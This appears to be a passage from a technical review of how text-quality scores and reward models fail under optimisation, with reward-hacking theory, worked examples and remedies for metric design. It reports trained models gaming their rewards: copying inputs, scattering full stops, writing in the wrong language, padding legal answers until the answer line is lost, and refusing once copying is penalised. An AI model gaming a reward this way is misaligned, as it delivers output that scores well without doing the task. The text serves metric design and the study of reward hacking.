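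The correlations alone don't prove a fault. Even a score that agreed perfectly with human judges would have a top output, and systems whose outputs resembled it would deserve their high scores. An earlier study by Agrawal and others found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own translations. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did no harm there. Their argument is more convincing as a warning about optimisation, because optimising a score moves outputs towards the top output whether or not that output is good.

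### Four ways for a score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. All four occur with text scores.

The simplest is selection on noise, which they call regressional. If a score equals quality plus random error, the top-scoring outputs tend to be those with lucky errors. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the score is

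> variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the noise in a score have equal variances, half the gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Part of the gain from keeping the translation with the best COMET-QE score is probably noise. This noise makes the improvement smaller than it looks, but it doesn't make the output worse.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. For example, the Flesch-Kincaid formula was never fitted to text with a full stop after every word, so its score may not reflect how readable such text is.

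A causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. For instance, shortening the sentences of a text on an unfamiliar subject doesn't make the subject more familiar.

The last variant is adversarial and involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. Goto and colleagues imitated such a person when they built systems to game correction scores. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A model that learns to copy because copying raises its score arguably belongs here too.

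### Scores that can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is still unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

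A language model doesn't follow a fixed plan. It produces different outputs with different probabilities, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose there are three possible outputs:

| Output | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 |
| Small edit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Full rewrite | 1 | 1 |

The score ranks the full rewrite, the small edit and the copy correctly. But a model that always makes the small edit averages 0.7 on the score and 0.4 on quality, while a model that rewrites fully 60% of the time and copies otherwise averages 0.6 on both. Moving from the second model to the first raises the score and lowers the quality.

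Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can assign any probabilities to its outputs, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible model exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true even among models that already do well on the proxy. For a finite list of models, other unhackable proxies always exist, but a given score may not be one of them.

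The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. In it, a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change is merely possible, which Skalse and colleagues stress is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the starting model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its starting level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions. Under this definition, a reward doesn't count as hacked if it improves the output, even by less than it could have.

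### How far can optimisation go?

The best measurements come from reward models. These learn to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and their predictions then serve as the reward in training. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, since both estimate how good people would find a text. Yet papers in one field rarely cite the other. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, picked the better of two translations into Chinese in 86% of hard cases from a reward-model benchmark, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. Gehrmann still advises against merging the two fields, citing Goodhart's law.

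Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n outputs and keeping the best. They tracked how far the outputs had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, the same distance that a KL penalty restricts. With d as the square root of that distance, the gain in true score followed these formulas:

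> best of n: d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, because the true score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extreme outputs, unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their judge was also a model, so the curves don't capture any difference between its scores and people's judgments.

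*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of human comparisons and K the permitted KL distance, the achievable gain grows roughly as

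> √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more real gain and risks over-optimisation. In the tests, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase in data that raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak gains well, though for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The tests covered best of n and a related way of reweighting outputs, but not training models on the proxies. The result also gives little reassurance about hand-built scores. BLEU against the source doesn't learn from comparisons, so collecting more of them won't stop it from favouring copies.

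Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a score is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs correctly. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and others in which quality can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Optimising an imperfect score may not improve quality even at first. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for case citations, legal terms and length. The reward rose steadily while correctness stayed flat, and in the final test accuracy had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model wrote 193 words instead of 107, but gave a properly formatted answer only 10.9% of the time, down from 90.0%. The reward favoured more words than the output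 limit allowed, so the model ran out of space before the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid answering, but they prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward if leaving out the answer doesn't reduce the features it counts.

### When a KL penalty doesn't protect

A KL penalty should help if a score is reliable near the original model's outputs and unreliable far from them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

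Suppose the chance that the score overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. The original model then produces an output overrated by at least 1,000 points about once in a billion attempts. A new model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, at a KL distance of only 0.15. If the outputs are overrated by a million points instead, producing them once in 100,000 attempts gives the same gain, and the distance falls to 0.0003. With ever more extreme errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, and its true quality hardly changes.

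If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty instead raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards, but a model that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, at a KL distance of over 13.

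*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a different measure of distance, Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited score inflation for a broad class of heavy tails.

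Heavy tails probably don't explain the shortcuts that do less, though. Most of the scores involved have a maximum, such as 100 for BLEU or 0 for MetricX, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. A likelier explanation is that the scores break their other condition, that errors be independent of quality. In their example, the score is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on outputs of middling quality. Strong optimisation then selects middling outputs, because only those can be badly overrated. Similarly, the errors of a score based on overlap with the source depend on how much the system has changed, and the score overrates unchanged outputs the most.

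### Why doing less is so easy to learn

A system hardly has to search for these shortcuts, because it can simply copy its input, add a full stop anywhere, or stop writing after any sentence. By contrast, the attack on the correction score SOME needed a search through more than a million sentences.

The cheap output also tends to lie close to what the model already produces. If training raises the probability of some kind of output from q to r, the smallest KL distance that allows this is

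> r × log(r/q) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − q))

When Liu and colleagues trained a translation model on MetricX alone, output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. That change requires a distance of at least 2.1, about the same as keeping the best of 21 outputs. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, fully copied answers rose from 15% to 81%, which requires at least 1.1, or the best of seven. Both distances are small compared with those in the best-of-n tests by Gao and colleagues, which went up to 10. The training runs probably moved further than these minimums, since other things changed too. A limit tight enough to rule out such shortcuts would also rule out useful changes of the same size.

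Many of these outputs also get an extreme value on one part of a score. A copy has the highest possible overlap with the source, and a refusal contains no copied text. When a score adds its parts together, a perfect result on one part can make up for a failure on another.

This is also why penalising a single shortcut often leads to a different one. Suppose that a share c of an answer's sentences are copied, a share v are too vague to be wrong, and the rest are informative sentences in the model's own words. A checker accepts 96% of the copied sentences, 95% of the vague ones and 85% of the informative ones. The reward is the share it accepts:

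> R = 0.85 + 0.11c + 0.10v

The best answer under this reward copies everything (c = 1, v = 0) and scores 0.96. Now subtract 0.12c as a penalty for copying:

> R = 0.85 − 0.01c + 0.10v

With the penalty, copying no longer raises the score but vagueness still does, so the best answer is now entirely vague (c = 0, v = 1) and scores 0.95. Like the previous best answer, it contains no informative sentences. Something similar happened to Pham and colleagues, whose model refused most questions once copying was penalised.

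Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version. If a proxy leaves out some of the qualities that people care about, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends up at its minimum. One of their examples is a recommender system with four equally valuable qualities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each quality at 5. Optimising a proxy that counts only two of the qualities raises those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1. If they can, the total may be much lower.

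The proof assumes that the qualities compete for limited resources, so that reducing one always makes room for more of another. Qualities of a text don't always compete. For example, correcting the grammar of a sentence usually makes it more fluent too.

### When does moderate optimisation help?

Training on a flawed score can still improve a system. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose at first. After Roit and colleagues trained a summarisation model on an imperfect classifier, people judged its summaries more accurate. People also preferred the Traditional Chinese translations from Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' model after it was trained on reference-free scores.

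*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that, under simplifying assumptions, a small training step on a proxy should raise an expert's ratings if the proxy's scores and those ratings are positively correlated on a set of prompts. But the benefit can be brief. When the proxy predicted only a numerical score, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round, even though the researchers kept updating the proxy.

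A simple model shows how a cheap output can turn early improvement into decline. Suppose that a share q of a model's outputs are copies, and that they score a points higher than the others on average but are b points worse in quality. Among the other outputs, score and quality have a positive covariance of C, so better outputs tend to score higher. A small step towards higher-scoring outputs then improves average quality only if

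> q < C / (a × b)

With C = 0.3, a = 2 and b = 3, the limit is 5%. While q is below that, the ordinary outputs outweigh the copies and quality rises. But copies score above average, so each step also makes them more common. If C, a and b stay the same, quality starts to fall once q passes 5%.

This could explain why the translation model NLLB-200 improved under such a reward, while LLaMAX, which already produced some output in the wrong language, collapsed under a similar one.

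The model also implies that a developer should check how score and quality correlate among the outputs of one system, including the few that do almost nothing, because training depends on that correlation. SOME ranks finished correction systems almost exactly as people do, but this does not establish the correlation within one system.

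## How can a score be built so that doing nothing does not win?

Developers have tried several remedies, such as measuring improvement over the source or multiplying scores instead of adding them. Each remedy blocks some shortcuts but not others, so before choosing one, it helps to check which shortcuts the score allows.

### Try to cheat the score first

The cheapest check is to write a few systems that do no useful work and score them next to real ones.

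| Trivial system | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Return the source | The score mostly measures closeness to the source |
| Change one word | Any small change is enough |
| Add full stops at random | The score depends on sentence length |
| Delete the longest sentences | Missing content costs little |
| Return the same sentence every time | The source hardly matters |

A sound score doesn't have to put the copy last. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, had three native speakers compare the output of 12 systems from the 2014 error correction competition with the untouched source. The source came fifth of 13, ahead of eight of the systems. The automatic scores, all of which used human references, put it in quite different places:

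| Ranking | Place of the source | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 5th | |
| BLEU | 2nd | −0.13 |
| I-measure | 2nd | −0.05 |
| M2 | 13th | 0.36 |
| GLEU | 5th | 0.54 |
| GLEU with a penalty for errors left in place | 13th | 0.20 |

M2 is the program that computed F0.5 for the competition, so an unchanged copy of the input scores zero and can't do better than last. But M2 can still rank other useless output highly. Napoles and colleagues found that a system returning the single letter "X" for every sentence would have come sixth on M2, which treats the deletion of a long phrase as one edit.

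The researchers' own score, GLEU, is a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to words the system changed to match the reference. It ranks the unchanged source exactly where human judges did, but the researchers picked the better of its two versions using the same 12 systems. Those systems are also old, and *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports that most scores agree less well with human judges on neural systems than on earlier ones.

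It helps to count how often the unchanged copy beats a real system on individual sentences, as well as comparing average scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that human rankings come from such comparisons, while automatic rankings usually come from average scores, and proposes producing both the same way.

### Measuring from the copy

Subtracting the copy's score from every output's score gives doing nothing a score of 0, but by itself this changes very little. If the score is BLEU against the source, every edit then gets a negative number, so the copy still scores highest. The subtraction is useful only if good edits score above 0.

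Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, designed the I-measure with this in mind. A program lines up the source, the output and a reference word by word, then counts four things:

- TP: errors that the system fixed
- TN: correct words that it left alone
- FP: wrong edits
- FN: errors that it missed

If the system replaces an error with a different error, that counts as half a wrong edit and half a missed error. The counts give a weighted accuracy, in which edits matter twice as much as words left alone:

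> WAcc = (2 × TP + TN) / (2 × (TP + FP) + TN + FN)

The I-measure compares the system's accuracy with the copy's:

> if the system is better: I = (WAcc of system − WAcc of copy) / (1 − WAcc of copy)
>
> if it is worse: I = WAcc of system / WAcc of copy − 1

A perfect correction gets 1, a completely wrong one −1, and an unchanged faulty sentence 0.

If a ten-word text has four errors, an unchanged copy has an accuracy of 0.60. A system that fixes all four errors but spoils one correct word has an accuracy of 0.87 and an I-measure of 0.67. A system that fixes only one error and spoils one correct word has an accuracy of 0.58, so its I-measure is −0.03. This second system would score 0.42 on F0.5 and the copy 0, even though the system's text is no better than the original.

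This design is sensible, but its results were odd. When Felice and Briscoe rescored the 12 competition systems, only UFC beat the copy, and UFC had done almost nothing. It had fixed 19 of 684 errors and made 7 wrong edits. CAMB, which people ranked first, had fixed 386 errors and made 641 wrong edits, and it came second to last.

The formula explains why. Suppose that a share p of a system's edits fix an error and the rest spoil a correct word. Each edit adds 1 to the denominator of WAcc. A right one adds 2 to the numerator and a wrong one takes 1 away, so editing raises the accuracy only if

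> p > (1 + WAcc) / 3

The copy's accuracy in this test was about 0.95, which puts the threshold at 65%. UFC's edits were right 73% of the time, and no other system reached 50%. Since a valid correction that isn't in the references counts as wrong, even a good corrector could fall below the threshold.

Felice and Briscoe argue that a system that reliably improves a text serves users better than one that fixes more errors but leaves the text worse overall. That's reasonable for users who accept corrections without checking them. The human judges also thought most of the systems did harm, but they disagreed with the I-measure's scores about which ones did. Those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with BLEU and about zero with the human ranking.

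### Adding or multiplying

Most evaluators want more than one quality, so they have to combine scores. Suppose that a copy gets 1.0 for meaning and 0 for simplicity gained, while a good rewrite gets 0.85 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the copy wins:

> copy: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
>
> rewrite: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the two scores are multiplied instead, the copy gets 1.0 × 0 = 0 and the rewrite 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

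Changing the weights would also work here. The rewrite loses 0.15 in meaning and gains 0.5 in simplicity, so the copy wins only when the weight on meaning is above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 77%. But this threshold varies by sentence. A rewrite that gains only 0.1 in simplicity for the same loss would beat the copy only if the weight on meaning were below 40%. Multiplying the two scores avoids this tuning, because the copy scores zero and any rewrite that keeps some meaning and gains some simplicity scores above zero.

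Multiplying protects against outputs that fail completely on one quality, but an output that scores only half marks on one quality can still win. Suppose a third output drops half the content and becomes very simple, scoring 0.5 for meaning and 1.0 for simplicity. Its product is 0.5, which beats the good rewrite. The weighted sum would have given it 0.60 and put it last.

A product can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, if every candidate in a training group scores zero on some component.

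The best example of a product in use comes from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*. They trained GPT-2 to simplify paragraphs of news without any references, using a reward that multiplied these components:

- Simplicity combines the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a measure of how common the new words are.
- Fluency combines a language model's probability with a second model that learns, during training, to tell the simplifier's output from real paragraphs.
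- Salience is the share of blanked-out words in the original that a model can fill in after reading the output.
- Two guardrails set the whole reward to zero. One triggers if the output is shorter than 60% or longer than 150% of the original, and the other if it contains a name that isn't in the original.

They tested removing one component at a time. Without fluency, the model learned to scatter full stops, as in "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Without salience, it left out facts, such as the rover's 3,000 days on the planet, and no longer mentioned Mars by name. Without simplicity, its version of the same passage scored as harder to read than the original on readability measures.

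The full model lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of all 500 test paragraphs, which isn't surprising, because the reward included that measure. On Lexile, a readability measure that the reward didn't include, 72% of the outputs improved, compared with 79% of the versions by professional editors. The outputs also kept less of the content, with a salience score of 0.64 against 0.75 for the editors' versions.

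Laban and colleagues also had people answer questions about news articles, resubmitting until every answer was right. Readers took 143 seconds with the model's version and 174 with the original, which may partly be because the model's version was 13% shorter. Adjusted for length, the model's version was only 6% faster than the original, while the editors' version, which was longer than the original, was 15% faster. The adjustment may be too strict, because it assumes that time rises in proportion to length, and the measured correlation between the two was only 0.09.

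### Paying for difference

Instead of waiting for a simplicity score to offset the copy's advantage, a score can pay directly for being unlike the source. Paraphrasing researchers do this because a paraphrase that repeats the original is useless. One of their measures, iBLEU, subtracts overlap with the source from overlap with a reference:

> iBLEU = α × BLEU against the reference − (1 − α) × BLEU against the source

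*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) introduces ParaScore, which combines similarity of meaning with explicit credit for different wording. It also found that reference-free scores were better than reference-based ones at judging paraphrases. Most of the paraphrases it tested were closer in wording to the source than to the reference, so comparing them with the reference was less informative.

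A difference from the source earns credit whether or not it's an improvement. In the committee example, with the careful rewrite as the reference and α at 0.8, an unchanged output has a BLEU of 33 against the reference and 100 against the source, so its iBLEU is about 6. Changing "rejected" to "approved" reverses the committee's decision, but BLEU against the reference stays at 33 because the reference has "turned it down" at that point. BLEU against the source falls to 90, so iBLEU rises to about 8.

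The reference gives iBLEU some protection against rewarding needless changes. If the reference is identical to the source because nothing needed changing, iBLEU becomes (2α − 1) × BLEU, and an unchanged copy scores highest whenever α is above one half. A reference-free version lacks this protection. If two wordings get the same meaning score, the one with more changed words always scores higher, even when the original wording was better. Capping the credit for changes would limit this problem, since changes beyond the cap would add nothing to the score.

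Rewarding outputs for differing from the input therefore suits paraphrasing, where new wording is the goal, much better than error correction, where it's only a side effect. Penalising exact copies, as in the Catalan experiment, is a milder version of the same idea.

### A target instead of "simpler is better"

If a score always rises as text gets simpler, a system can keep raising it by splitting more sentences. A score based on a target level of simplicity penalizes text that is too simple as much as text that is not simple enough.

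Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2023), in *Simplicity Level Estimate (SLE)*, trained a language model to predict how simple a sentence is. Their data came from Newsela, where editors rewrite each news article at several reading levels, numbered from 0 for the original to 4 for the simplest. Evaluators can use the predicted level on its own, subtract the source's level to get a gain, or measure the distance from a chosen target:

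> error = |SLE of output − target level|

The gain agreed fairly well with human ratings of simplicity. On 100 simplifications written by people, its correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.35 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade and 0.53 for LENS, a learned score that needs references.

SLE still depends partly on sentence length, however. Newsela gives a level to a whole article, so Cripwell and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade to estimate which of its sentences were easier. They adjusted the sentences' labels within a range of about one level either way, raising those of shorter, plainer sentences. This improved the correlation with human judgments from 0.48 to 0.52, but the model learned partly from a formula that rates text as easier when full stops are added.

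*Keep it Simple* sets its target according to how hard the source is. Laban and colleagues first asked for a drop of four grades from every paragraph, then found that Newsela's editors simplify hard paragraphs more than easy ones. For a source between grades 4 and 12, the new target is a drop of

> 0.5 × grade of source − 1.9

The score is 1 at the target and falls in a straight line to 0 as the result moves away from it. The committee's sentence has a grade of 10.98, so its target is a drop of 3.59. If the score falls equally fast on both sides, the various versions get these results:

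| Output | Drop in grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| "proposal" becomes "plan" | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| One added full stop | 4.68 | 0.70 |
| Two added full stops | 6.24 | 0.26 |
| Careful rewrite | 7.72 | 0 |

The target stops the over-splitting, but adding a single full stop now gets the best score, and the careful rewrite scores zero because it is too simple. This example is a little unfair to the method, which its designers fitted to paragraphs and combined with other components. Still, a target only sets how far a measure should move, so it doesn't help when the measure moves for the wrong reasons.

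Another problem is that researchers apply SLE to a whole document by averaging the levels of its sentences. A document with half its sentences at level 0 and half at level 4 would then hit a target of 2 exactly, even though it would be uncomfortable to read.

### Reporting simplicity and meaning separately

People who evaluate a system, unlike people who train one, don't have to reduce everything to one number, and they have good reason not to. Simplicity and meaning often conflict, as they did in the SAMSA study. In *Sentence Simplification with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018), human ratings of the two had a correlation of −0.64.

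*Evaluating Document Simplification* (Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent, 2024) scores four systems on each quality separately, without references. For meaning, it measures both how well the source supports the output and how much of the source the output covers, since a short output can do well on the first alone. It also reports BLEU against the source, but only as a warning sign, because a system with high meaning scores and very high overlap has probably changed too little.

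None of the four systems had the best scores for both meaning and simplicity. On Newsela articles, the one with the best meaning scores also had the longest outputs, the highest overlap with the source and the worst simplicity scores. All four had better meaning scores than the professional editors and worse simplicity scores. A single combined score could have ranked the system that changed the text least above the other three, or even above the editors.

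Reporting each component separately doesn't fix a bad component, though. The same study tested the systems on Wikipedia articles and had people judge 250 paragraphs. People rated one system the most faithful to the source, approving 76% of its paragraphs, but it had the lowest overall scores on all three automatic measures of meaning.

It's also hard to know whether a component measures the quality it is named after. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) argues that most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings of simplicity or meaning are spurious, because fluent outputs are rated higher on everything. On simplifications written by people, nearly all of which are fluent, it found that only QuestEval still correlated significantly with ratings of meaning. When Cripwell and colleagues recalculated the simplicity results on this data, they got much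 higher correlations for the reference-based scores, and the original code was no longer available to explain the difference.

### Do learned scores resist the shortcuts?

A score trained on human ratings might learn to penalize copying without an explicit rule. Two reference-free scores for simplification, REFeREE and LENS-SALSA, approach this differently.

Huang and Kochmar (2024), in *REFEREE*, first trained a model to imitate existing automatic measures, including overlap with the source, perplexity and the Flesch-Kincaid grade. They then tuned it on human ratings. Some of those measures favour copying and splitting, so the human ratings have to correct for them. The training data also included outputs they had deliberately damaged by deleting, scrambling or swapping words. Without these outputs, agreement with people fell from 0.36 to 0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1.

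LENS-SALSA learned from human labels of individual edits. In *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators marked 19,000 edits in 840 simplifications, sorted them into 21 types and rated how much each one helped or harmed. One type is "trivial change", for edits such as inserting "the". A near-copy contains few helpful edits, so a model trained on these labels has some basis for scoring it lower.

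Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025), in *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*, tested both scores on 60 simplified news texts by ChatGPT. For each text they made a near-copy, by taking the original article and paraphrasing 10% of its sentences without making them simpler. They also made a cut version by removing the longest 20% of ChatGPT's sentences. A good score should rank both below ChatGPT's full version:

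| Score | Near-copy ranked lower | Cut version ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| REFeREE | 91.7% | 10.7% |
| LENS-SALSA | 90.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to give ratings | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| SARI | 43.3% | 88.3% |
| SLE | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| BERTScore | 15.6% | 83.3% |

REFeREE and LENS-SALSA rarely overrate near-copies. But REFeREE scored the cut version higher almost nine times out of ten, so a system trained on it could learn to drop its longest sentences. Apart from Llama 3, the scores that were best at marking down the cut version were the ones that overrated near-copies. SARI and BERTScore scored near-copies higher more than half the time, even though both compare the output with a reference.

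SLE's result is puzzling because SLE is supposed to measure simplicity, and the near-copies were no simpler than the originals. It was trained on single sentences, so it might have been less reliable on whole texts, but scoring the texts in smaller pieces only raised the figure from 26.7% to 31.7%.

The same change helped REFeREE with the cuts. Maddela and Alva-Manchego matched related sentences in the source and output, scored each group separately and averaged the results. REFeREE then ranked the cut version lower 76.3% of the time, but its figure for near-copies fell to 70.3%.

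None of these studies tested mechanical splitting. REFeREE's scores matched human judgments slightly better than LENS's did when comparing simplifications that split sentences, but this doesn't show how it would score a simplification with full stops added at random. The human data gives some reason for hope, because Heineman and colleagues found that splitting was the easiest edit for every system and that even very cautious models made about as many splits as people did. The number of splits is therefore a weak guide to which outputs are good, so a score trained on this data was less likely to learn to rely on it.

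Huang and Kochmar themselves recommend using reference-free scores as diagnostic tools alongside human evaluation, because a system can over-optimise them.

### When copying is right

Most of these remedies assume that the source needs changing, but often it doesn't. Learners write plenty of correct sentences, and a long article usually contains some that are already simple. For those sentences, an unchanged copy is the best output, and a rule that penalizes it does harm.

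Multiplying meaning preservation by simplicity gain works especially badly for sentences that are already easy. An unchanged copy scores 0, while a slightly worse version with a meaning score of 0.9 and a measured simplicity gain of 0.02 scores 0.018. A model trained on this reward would learn to change every sentence, even when no change is needed.

*Keep it Simple* has this fault despite its adjustable target. For a paragraph below grade 4, the target is a drop of only 0.1 in grade level, which requires almost no change. But an unchanged paragraph misses that target by 100%, so its grade-level score is 0, and the whole reward is also 0 because the scores are multiplied together.

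The I-measure correctly rewards leaving an error-free sentence unchanged. The unchanged copy already has an accuracy of 1, and Felice and Briscoe define its score as 1 instead of 0. Any edit that departs from the references gets a negative score. This works because a reference shows that nothing needed fixing, whereas a reference-free score has to be computed without that information.

One way to do that in simplification is to reward the level an output reaches, not the distance it has moved. Suppose that the target is level 3 on SLE's scale from 0 to 4, and the reward is

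> meaning × (1 − |level − 3| / 4)

| Source | Output | Meaning | Level | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (level 0) | Copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hard (level 0) | Rewrite | 0.85 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| Easy (level 3) | Copy | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Easy (level 3) | Rewrite | 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

The same rule picks the rewrite for the hard source and the copy for the easy one. But it depends on an accurate estimate of the level, and SLE's predictions for single sentences were off by 0.92 levels on average. Part of that error arises because the labels were assigned to whole articles, not to individual sentences. The average error for whole documents was 0.45 levels, so the rule is safer to use on them.

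Correction systems need a similar judgment about whether a sentence contains an error. A fixed bonus for leaving correct sentences alone, like the 6 points in the earlier example, can easily be too large. Whichever rule they choose, developers should include sources that need no change in the test data and report results for them separately. An overall average can hide the fact that a system edits too little when a source needs changes and too much when it doesn't.

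### Before optimising a score

1. Decide what a reader should gain from the output, and collect some sources that need no change as well as many that do.
2. Score the copy, the one-word swap, the random full stops, the cut and the constant sentence. If any of them comes close to the best real system, change the score before training on it.
3. Check how the score combines its parts. Try an output that is perfect on one part and useless on another, then one that is only mediocre on one.
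4. Set a target level, or at least a limit, for anything that a system can push too far, such as sentence length or difference from the source.
5. Have people rate a sample of outputs from the system that is about to be trained, and check that better ratings go with higher scores within that sample.
6. During training, track output length, the number of sentences, overlap with the source and the share of outputs left unchanged. Keep these out of the reward, so that they still work as warnings.
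7. Read the highest-scoring outputs at regular intervals, and go back to an earlier version of the model if they are getting worse.
8. Judge the final system by something the reward didn't contain, preferably whether readers understand the text.
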